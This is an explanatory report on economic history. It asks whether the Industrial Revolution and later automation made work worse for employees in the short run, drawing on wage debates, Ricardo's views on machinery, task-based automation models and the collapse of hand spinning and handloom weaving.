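# Do technological revolutions make work worse for employees in the short run? The Industrial Revolution record and later evidence

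## The question, and Britain between 1760 and 1850

The Industrial Revolution was Britain's change, between about 1760 and 1850, from an economy of farms, workshops and home production to one of powered machines, factories and, towards the end, railways. In the long run it made people far richer. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2021) describes it as the start of a world in which the median person would live better than the richest people of earlier times. He notes that by its traditional dating it lasted two generations. There is much less agreement about whether the people who worked during those generations gained or lost by it, and the spread of artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the question.

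In June 2026 the Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor, in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, described the debate as circular. One side points out that the Industrial Revolution led to higher real wages and more jobs. The other replies with "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for the decades from roughly 1790 to 1840 when British output per worker rose but real wages hardly did. The first side answers that a different measure of wages gives a different result. O'Connor thinks both sides are wrong to focus on wages. The data are patchy, and Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal unions or welfare state, so she sees little reason to expect wages to be set the same way again. Her main objection is that wage series don't show how much the work itself changed. She cites the historian E. P. Thompson's list of what workers fought over besides the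 cost of living: health, hours, child labour, security and independence.

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) makes the optimists' case. It concedes that wages grew slowly between 1790 and 1840, but no more slowly than in the half-century before. It also reports that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and that unemployment generally stayed modest. It blames the hardship on politicians rather than machines, because war and tariffs on imported grain made food expensive. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) is more pessimistic, reporting that real wages stayed largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s while working conditions got worse.

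Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people answering different questions. The Economist asks whether machines harmed the average worker, while O'Connor asks what happened to particular workers and to aspects of their jobs other than pay. A person could accept most of what each of them says. A claim that work got "worse" needs to specify for whom, in what respect, over how long, and compared with what.

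### For whom, and for how long

A new machine affects three groups of workers. Some incumbents (people already in the occupation when the machine arrives) lose their work to displacement, meaning that machines take over their tasks. Other incumbents keep their jobs and work alongside the machine. Entrants start work after it has arrived. In cotton, the best-paid new spinning jobs went mostly to men, while most of the displaced hand spinners were women, so average pay in spinning could rise without benefiting the displaced workers. O'Connor illustrates this with Sissy, the schoolgirl in Dickens's *Hard Times*, who cannot call a rich nation prosperous without knowing "who had got the money".

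Job counts have the same weakness. The growth from 4.5 million to 12 million workers was due in large part to population growth, and a whole trade could be ruined while the total rose. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, accept that more jobs have been created than lost as new technology spread over the last two hundred years. They add that some workers lost their jobs or saw their skills lose value along the way, and that there may have been no displacement on the scale of 1750 to 1850 since.

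In this report, "short run" means up to one working life, about forty years, rather than the usual months or few years, because after that the gains reach different people. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, quote Mokyr and two co-authors as saying that wages in Britain did eventually catch up with productivity, but by many estimates took longer than an average working lifetime. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1790 was fifty-five in 1830, and by Allen's dating the pause in wage growth had still not ended.

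### Pay, prices and the labour share

Money wages mean little until they are adjusted for prices, which can be done in two ways. The real wage is pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy, and the product wage is pay adjusted for the prices of what they produce. If a mill hand's pay rises by 10 per cent while the price of cloth stays the same and food and rent go up by 20 per cent, the product wage rises by 10 per cent and the real wage falls by about 8 per cent. The "different measure" in O'Connor's exchange is a product wage. The Economist adjusts wages by the average price of everything Britain produced, and on that measure they grew more than when adjusted for consumer prices.

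The labour share, the part of national or industry income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital or land, ties the two together. If everyone works for wages, the labour share is pay per worker divided by the money value of output per worker. Rearranged, and with pay then divided by the prices workers face, this gives:

real wage = labour share × output per worker × (price of output ÷ price of what workers buy)

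So a flat real wage has three possible causes. Owners may be taking a larger share, output per worker may be growing slowly, or food may be getting more expensive relative to the things the country makes. People who stress Engels' pause emphasise the first, while The Economist's writers emphasise the other two. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) also emphasises the other two, and puts growth in output per worker below 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830. At that rate, output per worker rises by at most 17 per cent over a forty-year working life, which leaves little to share out. ITIF also cites a study in which the labour share changed little between 1820 and 1870, but this is weaker support than it looks because the pause began some thirty years before 1820.

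### What a measure of work beyond pay contains

O'Connor's objection would be hard to act on if we could measure only pay. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider (2025) has tried to measure the rest in *Job Quality in History*, with a set of Historical Job Quality Indicators. He chose what to include by looking at what workers struck and petitioned over, why they quit, what they demanded compensation for, and which kinds of work employers had to pay extra for. The indicators cover eight aspects of a job that workers valued, that widened what they could do with their lives, and that left evidence in the surviving sources. Research on present-day jobs has reached a similar result. Economics Observatory's *Beyond wages* counts seven dimensions of job quality, including pay.

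An earlier working paper, Schneider's *Good Jobs and Bad Jobs in History* (2023), sets out the scoring. For pay, he divides a week's earnings by the cost of a week's basket of goods, with the basket scaled down to 85 per cent for occupations made up mainly of women and to 60 per cent for children's jobs. A ratio of 1 means the wage just buys the basket. For hours, he uses the hours actually worked. He scores the other six aspects from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) against written criteria. On control, for example, a job gets 1 if the employer decides where, how and in what order the work happens, and 5 if the worker decides.

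He then applied the measure to cotton and wool spinning. The water frame and its successor, the throstle, spun thread continuously while an operative, usually a woman or child, mended breaks. The mule spun finer thread in strokes, and its operative, usually a man, set the pace and hired his own assistants.

| | Hand spinner, 1770 | Hand spinner, 1830 | Frame or throstle operative, 1830 | Mule operative, 1830 |
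|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay (multiple of basket) | 1.13 | 0.48 | 3.43 | 9.86 |
| Hours a week | 48 | 48 | 69 | 66 |
| Stability of earnings | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety from accidents | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Long-term health | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Control | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Intensity (5 = least tiring) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Variety | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The woman at the frame (third column) earned three times as much as the hand spinner (first column), measured in baskets, and about twice as much per hour. She also worked some twenty hours more each week, at a more dangerous and tiring job in which she decided almost nothing. Whether her job was better or worse depends on how much weight each row deserves. Schneider chooses not to combine the rows into one score, partly because any set of weights would reflect the researcher's own preferences. The mule operative kept the hand spinner's control and got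 the highest pay in the table, which is why Schneider calls the change male-biased.

Schneider doubts that factories' higher wages fully compensated workers for unpleasant work. Factory hands left their jobs often, and women who had lost their spinning work had few alternatives and could not have known what cotton dust would do to their lungs. His pay figures are open to challenge, though. He puts hand spinners' earnings at roughly 4 pence a day, while Allen had claimed 12 pence for the 1770s. At 12 pence, the ratio for 1770 would be about 3.3, and nearly all of the gain in pay from moving to the frame would disappear. Allen left the 12 pence figure out of a later reply, where he argued that low daily earnings reflected part-time work. The 48 hours are also an estimate, since no record of home spinners' hours survives.

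### Better than before, and better than without the machines

Even once a measure is chosen, a worker in 1830 can be compared either with the same kind of worker in, say, 1780, or with a worker in 1830 in a hypothetical Britain without the machines. Only the first comparison uses conditions that existed, and it is the one that people living through the change could feel. But it cannot show whether the machines caused the difference, because many other things changed between the two dates.

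Many things besides machines affected British workers' living standards in this period. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815 and was still paying the debt long afterwards. Bad weather ruined a run of harvests. The population grew fast, so more people competed for work and for food from a limited amount of land. The demographer Tony Wrigley, quoted in The Economist, thought it a "truly remarkable achievement" that purchasing power rose at all under that pressure. If pay would have fallen without machines, then flat pay with them counts as a gain. But population growth can't simply be treated as separate from industrialization, since some of it may have depended on the jobs that industry provided.

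Another place can serve as a stand-in for a Britain that did not industrialize. DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, compares real wages in London and Amsterdam. Wages in the two cities diverged in the nineteenth century, and he credits the difference to English industry and commerce. Yet that prosperity seems to have only kept London workers' living standards at about their 1730 level, so they were probably better off than they would have been without industrialization, but no better off than before it. Amsterdam is an imperfect substitute because the French wars hit Dutch trade hard. DeLong also gives Gregory Clark's more optimistic estimates, in which English real wages by the 1860s were probably 50 percent higher than in the previous century.

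The second test is easier to apply to a single trade than to a nation. High bread prices and war taxes affected nearly everyone, so when handloom weavers' pay collapsed while other workers' pay did not, the power loom is the most likely cause. Acemoglu and Johnson call the collapse in weaving "incontrovertible", while noting that historians dispute how average wages changed. The Economist's line about politicians and machines applies the second test to the average worker instead. It could be true even if a labourer in 1820 was no better fed than his father had been.

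### A short chronology

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, Richard Arkwright's water frame and Samuel Crompton's mule all date from the 1760s and 1770s. The jenny could fit in a cottage, but the frame needed water power. Arkwright's mill at Cromford in Derbyshire, which dates from the start of the 1770s, became the model for the factory. Powered mules followed in 1790. By then James Watt had made the steam engine efficient enough to drive a factory, but steam power spread slowly. In 1830 Britain had about 160,000 horsepower of steam in use, equivalent to a thousand modern cars according to The Economist. Weaving mechanised later than spinning. The power loom spread between 1800 and 1820, according to MIT researchers, and mills adopted it in large numbers only from the 1810s.

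Railways came in the 1830s. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam added to productivity only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were such a small part of the economy. On Allen's figures, wages rose in line with productivity only after the middle of the century. Optimists date the marked gains from about 1820, and ITIF quotes an article in the *Economic History Review* that finds the gains after that year even bigger than earlier optimists had claimed. Britain's overall mix of occupations changed little until the 1850s, so for most of the period the upheaval was concentrated in a few trades and districts, especially textiles.

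### Votes, unions and poor relief

Few people in those trades had any say in the laws that governed them. Until 1832 the right to vote depended on property and local custom, and Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, had no MP of its own. The Reform Act of that year gave it two and extended the vote to men in towns who occupied property with a rental value of at least £10 a year, which still left out most working men. Roughly one adult man in five in England and Wales could then vote. Urban working men gained the vote in 1867 and rural labourers in 1884, but no woman could vote in a parliamentary election until 1918. The Economist credits the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, with securing suffrage for working men, but Parliament rejected their petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848.

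Grain tariffs and restrictions on unions bear on the argument that politicians caused the hardship. After 1815, a Parliament full of landowners, who sold grain, kept bread expensive with tariffs, and the people who bought the bread could not vote them out. Parliament repealed the tariffs in 1846. Unions could do little in the meantime because laws of 1799 and 1800 banned workers from combining to raise wages. Parliament lifted the ban in 1824 but restricted strikes again a year later.

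England had an old and fairly extensive system of poor relief. Under a law of 1601 each parish taxed its property holders to support its own poor. From the 1790s many southern parishes topped up low wages according to the price of bread and the size of the family. An unemployed worker who had moved to a mill town might have no claim there, and the town could send the family back to its parish of origin. Parishes also cut costs by contracting out poor children to the factories as apprentices, which supplied the early mills with some of their labour. In 1834 Parliament tried to end payments to able-bodied people outside the workhouse, and it had life inside made deliberately less comfortable than that of the poorest independent labourer. Several northern textile districts resisted, and many went on paying small sums to people at home.

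## How a machine can raise output and lower pay

David Ricardo, the most influential British economist of his day, told the House of Commons in December 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". He was arguing against Robert Owen, a mill owner who distrusted machines and wanted to settle the poor in villages where they would farm with spades. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Ricardo reasoned that a manufacturer who could no longer sell all his cloth at a profit would move his time and capital into another trade. Ricardo retracted his claim about machinery less than two years later in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition (1821) of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

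The chapter opens with the view Ricardo was giving up. Suppose new machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, while people buy only twice as many. Half of the stocking makers lose their jobs. But the capital that paid them still exists, and its owner wants to earn a return on it. Because people's appetite for clothes and furniture has no obvious limit, the owner hires the same number of people to make something else. On this view, wages stay the same and goods get cheaper.

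Ricardo now thought it was a mistake to assume that the capital would still be there to pay wages. He imagines an owner with £20,000 who earns a 10 per cent profit. The owner has £7,000 in buildings and tools and uses the other £13,000 to pay workers, who spend it on the food and necessaries that they produce. One year the owner sets half of the workers to building a machine.

| | Before | While half build the machine | Afterwards |
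|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine at start of year | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The owner still has £20,000 of capital and £2,000 a year to live on, and so has no reason to regret the machine. But the money for wages has fallen by 58 per cent. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

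The example depends on the wage fund, an idea economists have since abandoned, in which employers set aside a stock of necessities in advance to pay workers. The machine in the example also reduces total output, whereas Britain's output was growing. A shorter case near the end of the chapter is closer to modern theory. A farmer with a hundred men finds that the food for fifty of them could instead feed horses, which would produce a bigger crop. If he switches, the farm produces more, but the fifty men lose their work unless the extra income is large enough to employ them as well.

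Readers have disagreed about how far Ricardo had changed his mind. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Thomas Malthus and J. R. McCulloch took the chapter as support for workers who opposed machines, while John Stuart Mill and, much later, John Hicks thought it answered them. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, take the milder view that Ricardo thought the harmful case rather restrictive and expected higher productivity to lead in the long run to more saving and more demand for labour. The chapter gives good grounds for this view. Ricardo says that inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings instead of diverting existing capital. He adds that cheaper goods would leave owners with more to save, which would "soon" pay for as much labour as before, though he doesn't say how soon. He also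 warns that if a country discouraged machinery, its capital would go abroad.

Ricardo kept to the revised view, though. In May 1823, when hand weavers from Stockport petitioned Parliament about their wages, he told the House that machinery was harmful "to the working classes generally". Hansard records that in the same debate he also refused to tolerate any law against it. It sounds as if he thought the harm was more than a rare exception.

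The reason he changed his mind is less certain. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change more to events than to his reading. Ricardo rejected a very similar argument by the economist John Barton in 1817, then sat on the Commons committee on the poor laws while handloom weavers' pay was collapsing. The dates fit only loosely, because weavers' pay had already fallen steeply by December 1819, when he was still defending machinery. His chapter on machinery also never mentions looms.

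### Average and marginal product

Modern economists can reach Ricardo's conclusion without a wage fund by distinguishing two measures of productivity. The average product of labour is total output divided by the number of workers. The marginal product is the output one more worker would add. An employer hires another worker only if the extra output sells for more than the wage, so when employers compete for workers, pay follows the marginal product.

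Suppose ten hand weavers each make ten pieces of cloth a week, and an eleventh, given a loom, would also make ten. The average and marginal products are both ten. The owner then replaces the weavers with power looms that make 300 pieces a week and need two attendants. The average product rises fifteenfold, to 150. But if two attendants can already mind every loom, a third might add only five pieces, by catching a few broken threads sooner, so the marginal product falls by half.

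Output and pay usually rise together, so many economists expect workers to gain from new technology. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that theory doesn't guarantee this, and that automation raises output without a matching rise in pay.

### Tasks that machines take and tasks that people gain

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, build this into a model of the whole economy. They treat production as a list of tasks. Making a shirt, for instance, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and selling the result. Either labour or capital can do each task, and a technology matters chiefly for how it changes which tasks each does. Total pay in an industry is the value the industry adds multiplied by labour's share of that value.

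When machines take over tasks, this displacement of workers lowers labour's share of income. Production also gets cheaper, which raises output and therefore the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Total pay rises only if this effect outweighs the displacement.

Growth in other sectors can help sustain demand for labour. Between about 1850 and 1870, as American farmers bought reapers and harvesters, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Total demand for labour still grew as activity moved into industry, which spent much more of its income on labour. Industry's own labour share also rose, from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890.

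Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute that second rise to new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines. In their model, new tasks always increase the demand for labour because they raise both output and the labour share. They estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement cut labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks added 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement cut it by 0.7 per cent a year and new tasks added only 0.35 per cent. These estimates are inferred from industries' labour shares, not from counts of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute falls that prices can't explain to automation and unexplained rises to new tasks, so the estimates would also include the effects of anything else that moved labour shares, such as weaker unions.

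### A worked example

Let machines do a share *a* of all tasks, and suppose that each task takes a fixed fraction of total spending however cheap it becomes. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas economy. If all tasks carry equal weight, the owners of machines receive *a* of national income and workers receive the rest:

wage = (1 − *a*) × output per worker

If *a* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the labour share falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 40 per cent (0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4). At 0.4 per cent a year, the upper limit ITIF gives for British growth between 1770 and 1830, that would take more than eighty years.

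The same model shows how good the machines must be. With a fixed number of workers and a fixed stock of machinery, the logarithm of the rise in output equals the share of tasks that changes hands (here 0.2) multiplied by the average logarithm of the cost advantage, meaning what a worker costs on those tasks divided by what a machine costs. Starting from an output of 100 per worker:

| Machine's cost on the new tasks | Output per worker | Wage | Machine owners' income per worker |
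|---|---|---|---|
| (Before) | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Half of a worker's | 115 | 57 | 57 |
| A fifth | 138 | 69 | 69 |
| A tenth | 158 | 79 | 79 |

In the model, a machine that halves the cost of the work is a good investment but cuts pay by 18 per cent. One that does the work for a tenth of the cost raises pay by 13 per cent, although its owners' income more than doubles. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but save little. Their modern example is automated customer service. The first power looms may be another, since in the 1800s they were hardly faster than handlooms. The model also implies that automation does more harm where labour is cheap, because replacing cheap workers saves less.

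Outside the Cobb-Douglas case, these numbers depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to tasks that have become cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 for American industries, against 1 for Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, spending on a task shrinks as its price drops, so cheap machines do many tasks but account for relatively little of the spending. If machine tasks cost a tenth as much as human ones throughout, an elasticity of 0.8 lowers the growth that the example needs from 40 to about 28 per cent. An elasticity above 1 raises it. Whatever the elasticity, automation reduces the labour share of the industry that adopts it.

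The formula also gives a product wage, so if food gets dearer relative to cloth, the real wage does worse than the table.

The most important simplification is that everybody earns the same wage. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, drop this assumption and let groups of workers differ in what they do well. They also assume that firms can buy any number of machines at a constant cost. Average pay, weighted by each group's share of income, then has to rise when firms automate, but pay can still fall for the group whose tasks the machines take. Displaced workers also look for other tasks, which lowers the pay of people who never competed with a machine.

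They test the model on 500 groups of American workers, sorted by education, sex, age, race and birthplace, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours per person fell by 8.2 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5 per cent. Comparing groups leaves out any gain that reached everyone, so it can't show whether the groups that lost tasks were worse off than they would have been without the machines.

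### When a cheaper good employs more people

Cheaper goods sell in larger quantities, which can save jobs in the trade that adopts the machines. A trade's total hours of work equal the quantity it sells multiplied by the labour in each unit. If a machine halves the labour in a pound of yarn, spinners keep their hours only if sales double. But the price would fall by less than half, because it also covers raw cotton. If labour made up half of the price and the machine cost nothing, yarn would become a quarter cheaper, and that price cut would have to double sales. Demand that responds this strongly to price is called elastic, and most goods don't have it for long.

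Yarn was an extreme case. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. Crompton's mule cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. In the early 1790s Britain imported 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year. Spinning that by hand would have taken about 13 billion hours, or more than four million people working 3,000 hours each, which is close to the entire British workforce of 1760. Machines did not take all those hours of work from people, because the market could grow that large only once yarn was cheap. By the early 1830s imports had reached 300 million pounds.

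Even so, the bigger gain in jobs came in weaving, the next stage of production. Cheap yarn lowered the price of cloth, people bought more of it, and each extra piece still needed a handloom weaver. Weaving took in many former spinners, and Acemoglu and Johnson think this experience explains Ricardo's early optimism. When the power loom later made weaving cheap, no other stage of production could absorb the weavers it displaced. Machines already did much of the spinning, so more cloth created few jobs there. Clothing was also a small part of household spending, so cheaper cloth left families with little extra to spend on other things.

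Even a tool that doesn't replace workers can hurt them if demand for what they produce is inelastic. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which makes a worker faster at drilling. If customers want hardly any more holes, there is less work for drillers and their pay can fall. This is a reason to be cautious about the common claim that technology which "augments" workers must benefit them.

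### Bargaining power

The account so far assumes that employers compete for workers and pay them what they add. Many economists think that pay also depends on bargaining, because both worker and employer lose something if they part. In the simplest version, the wage is what the worker could earn elsewhere, plus a fraction of the amount by which the value of the worker's output exceeds it. Take a worker who produces 100 and could earn 60 elsewhere. If the fraction is one half, the wage is 80, and a machine that raises output to 140 raises the wage to 100. If the fraction is one tenth, the wage is 64, and the same machine raises it only to 68. If machines have also ruined the alternative trade, so that the worker could earn only 40 elsewhere, the wage falls from 64 to 50 even though output is 40 per cent higher.

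British law held down both the share of the gain that workers could bargain for and the pay they could get elsewhere. The Combination Acts, which banned combining until 1824, bound only workers in practice. Acemoglu and Johnson report that the government did not enforce them against employers, and that factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another mill. Workers could not easily change the law, because fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Ricardo himself sat for the Irish borough of Portarlington, which had about twelve electors, and he probably never saw them, according to Cannan in *Ricardo in Parliament* (1894).

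Acemoglu and Johnson cite several models in which firms keep the gains. Where workers have little bargaining power, higher productivity mostly becomes profit, or attracts new firms that use the profit up. Technology can also weaken workers directly. An employer who can't watch people closely may pay them extra so that they have something to lose if they slack, and a factory or machine that makes watching easy removes the need for that extra pay. In models where employers can use coercion, a more valuable worker can get lower pay, because the employer has more reason to spend on control.

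Bargaining power is unlikely to explain everything. After Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, cotton factory workers' real wages still rose little until about 1850, though the restrictions it placed on strikes in 1825 make this a poor test. Workers also need profits to bargain over, and competition in cotton was fierce. Arkwright grew very rich from spinning machines, but Crompton died poor. Under such competition, much of the gain goes to customers through lower prices. Many of those customers were abroad, and cotton goods made up 42 per cent of British exports by value in 1814–16.

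### The reply that wages follow in time

Economists who put more trust in competition accept that a machine can cut pay at first, but argue that the cut can't last. High profits lead owners to build more machines and start more firms, which need workers for the tasks machines can't do. Competition for those workers raises wages until profits return to normal. If the price of machines doesn't rise as firms buy more of them, and workers are interchangeable, the whole saving ends up in wages.

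*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) presents a model in which automation lowers employment and may lower wages when the stock of capital is fixed. In the full version, capital accumulates and researchers choose between automating tasks and inventing new ones. The dispute over automation and pay is thus largely about how quickly these adjustments happen. Allen's explanation of Engels' pause also depends on how quickly capital accumulated.

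Mokyr and colleagues trace two centuries of economists replying that such harm is rare or temporary. James Steuart wrote in 1767 that machines would put people out of work only if they were introduced very suddenly, and then only for a time. Mill doubted in 1848 that improvements in production often harmed the working classes as a whole "even temporarily". In 1901 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell accepted that great inventions had at first reduced some workers to beggary, but he expected wages to rise as capital accumulated. He called the saver the friend of labour and the inventor "not infrequently its enemy".

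Acemoglu and Johnson think the optimists were right about jobs. They find no large-scale technological unemployment (lasting loss of work caused by a new technology) during the Industrial Revolution. Machines could do only a limited range of things, and factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Later, whole new industries appeared that the economists of the time had not foreseen. But Acemoglu and Johnson also find that new tasks were not central to British industry before the railways of the 1830s and were not widespread until after about 1850, which was too late to help someone who lost a trade in 1815.

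Mokyr and colleagues call the end of cottage industry a painful process and "by and large a one-generation affair", and they name the weavers' children, who could become engineers or telegraph operators, as the beneficiaries. Part of the adjustment may simply be the weavers' generation dying out. Writing about American unemployment in 1935, the labour economist Ewan Clague expected that in time "the surplus of older workers will be eliminated by age and death". Wages in a trade can recover this way even if none of the displaced workers regain what they lost.

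## Workers whose trades disappeared: hand spinners and handloom weavers

Around 1770 hand spinning probably employed more people in Britain than any other work outside farming, and nearly all of them were women and children. They spun wool, flax or cotton into yarn on a wheel at home, usually for a merchant who supplied the fibre and paid by the amount spun. William Radcliffe, in *Origin of the New System of Manufacture* (1828), remembered the loom as men's work and the hand-wheel as the work of women and boys. His mother taught him to card and spin cotton when he was still too young to weave. Families fitted spinning around other jobs, stopping at harvest and resuming in winter, when there was little farm work.

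Nobody counted the spinners at the time. In *Stranded spinsters*, Humphries and Schneider (2018) estimated their number by dividing the fibre that Britain processed by the amount one spinner could spin. By this estimate, the work would have taken more than 500,000 full-time spinners in 1750. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, which summarises his 2026 article in the journal *Past & Present*, puts the number around 1770 at about 700,000, or 8 per cent of the British population. The historian Craig Muldrew had suggested perhaps 10 per cent for England.

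Hand spinning paid little. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, think merchants in most places could act as a cartel and hold pay down. But poor families relied on the income. *Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, a pamphlet of about 1794 reprinted by the Modern History Sourcebook, describes counties where the new machines had left no hand spinning. A wife and four children could once add six or seven shillings a week to the father's pay, and now the family had only his. Men who combed wool might find something else, the writer thought, but a labourer's wife with small children needed work she could do at home. The writer also visited a mill and reckoned that 20 girls there did the work of 2,000 women and children. That is a campaigner's guess from one visit. The family budget is more believable because it is modest. Seven shillings among five spinners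 is about 17 pence each a week, less than an adult would earn at the 4 pence a day Schneider allows.

Few of these families could follow the work to the mills. The early mills stood beside fast rivers in places like the Peak District, while spinners lived all over the country. Humphries and Schneider point out that mill owners wanted women and children and had few jobs for men, so a labourer who moved his family there might gain their wages and lose his own.

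### Whether other work absorbed the spinners

For a long time historians gave this loss little weight. In 1926 J. H. Clapham thought that other rural work had replaced spinning and that only some widows and others who lived by spinning had suffered badly. Schneider and Vipond note that he offered no evidence for the replacement. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who usually took the workers' side, wrote in 1919 that any labour displaced by spinning machines was "soon absorbed by an expansion of trade", above all in weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson quote this passage and treat the loss of hand spinning as relatively painless compared with that of handloom weaving.

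According to Schneider, Joel Mokyr doubts that technology has ever caused large-scale job losses and long-term unemployment. He points to the 1960s, when people feared such losses but unemployment did not obviously rise. In a short version of their 2015 article, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth write of "largely failed predictions" of calamity. Other scholars accept that women's paid work declined but argue that women chose to give it up because they preferred housework or leisure.

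No unemployment statistics exist for the period, so Schneider tries to test these views in his article using statements from more than 200 sources about whether women in a particular place could get work, and what kind. The most important sources are the farming writer Arthur Young's reports on his tours of England around 1770, Frederick Eden's survey of the poor in 1797, and the answers that parishes gave to the royal commission on the poor laws, published in 1834.

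Young found spinning in more than half of the places he had information about, and women could get work almost everywhere. Eden, who covered fewer places, found only a handful where work was scarce or seasonal. By 1834 shortages of work for women were much more common. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied to the commission, 34 per cent said that women had little or irregular work, and 14 per cent said that they had none. In 19 per cent, including some of the 34 per cent, the work was seasonal. Schneider compared places that appear in both Young's reports and the commission's. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. In the 1830s none of them reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work.

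The Hammonds' claim is hard to reconcile with the number of jobs available. In 1820 the cotton industry employed about 126,000 people in factories and 240,000 at handlooms. Even if former hand spinners had taken all 366,000 jobs, only about half of Schneider's 700,000 would have had one, and in fact men held many of them. Wool and linen weaving also grew, and many spinners had worked only part of the year. These facts narrow the gap but seem unlikely to close it. Schneider makes a similar comparison with the 1851 census. By then less than 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

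The usual employment figures for cotton don't show the loss of hand-spinning jobs. They begin in 1788 with 60,000 people in spinning factories, 108,000 handloom weavers and no hand spinners, so the industry seems to gain jobs throughout.

Geography helps explain how the Hammonds could be right about what they described. They were writing about the aftermath of the 1779 riots against spinning machines in Lancashire, which had both the new mills and the boom in weaving. A Lancashire spinner might learn to weave, or her husband might earn enough at the loom to make up for her lost wages. Spinners in the Cotswolds had neither option. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who visited a poor Gloucestershire village in the 1820s. The blanket makers of Witney had once sent wool to all the surrounding villages for spinning, and Cobbett wrote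 that "this work is all now gone".

If wives had chosen to stop spinning because their husbands earned more, men's pay should have risen first. Humphries and Schneider (2021), in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, argue that spinning disappeared before men's earnings rose substantially. The parishes' answers also fit this account better, because the parishes reported a lack of work rather than a lack of willing women, and some mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Allen has long disagreed with Humphries and Schneider about how much spinners earned, but he agrees with them here. He writes that the machines created large-scale technological unemployment for the first time, and that farm labourers who had to support a family alone fed it on potatoes and porridge instead of white bread and beef. Choice may still explain some cases, such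 as weavers' wives around 1800, when their husbands earned unusually well.

Mokyr's doubts are harder to settle because the parishes' answers can't be turned into an unemployment rate. "Little work" could mean a bad month or a bad decade, and only about a tenth of the parishes in England and Wales replied. By the 1830s arable farms needed fewer workers and the population had grown a great deal, so spinning machines can't account for all of the shortage of work. A stronger test would compare villages that lost spinning with villages that kept it, but by then every village had lost it. Eden's survey suggests that the damage in most of the country came after 1797, as the machines spread from cotton to wool and flax.

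The evidence is better on how long the shortage lasted. In an earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), Schneider dates the effects from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s, about fifty years and longer than one working life. Most of the women who were short of winter work in 1834 had probably never earned a living by hand spinning. They were the spinners' daughters and granddaughters, and they had no equivalent work to enter. Schneider calls the episode atypical, though, because few technologies have hit so large a trade, and output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

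### The weavers' boom

The cheap yarn that ruined the spinners made handloom weavers prosperous for a time. When Young visited Manchester in 1768, a weaver and a building labourer earned about the same. From the late 1790s weavers earned much more than labourers, two or three times as much in the best years. Allen describes this premium as a rent, meaning a return on a skill that had become scarce.

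Allen checks the reported earnings with a calculation. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid the weaver by the piece, so:

weaver's weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven in a week

In 1800–14, a 29-yard piece of a standard cotton cloth sold for about 279 pence, of which the yarn cost 189. A good weaver made about two pieces in a 47.5-hour week. Weavers were exposed to falls in the price of cloth because only 90 pence per piece was left for them and the manufacturer together. If the price of yarn stayed the same, a 10 per cent fall in the price of cloth would have cut that 90 pence by almost a third.

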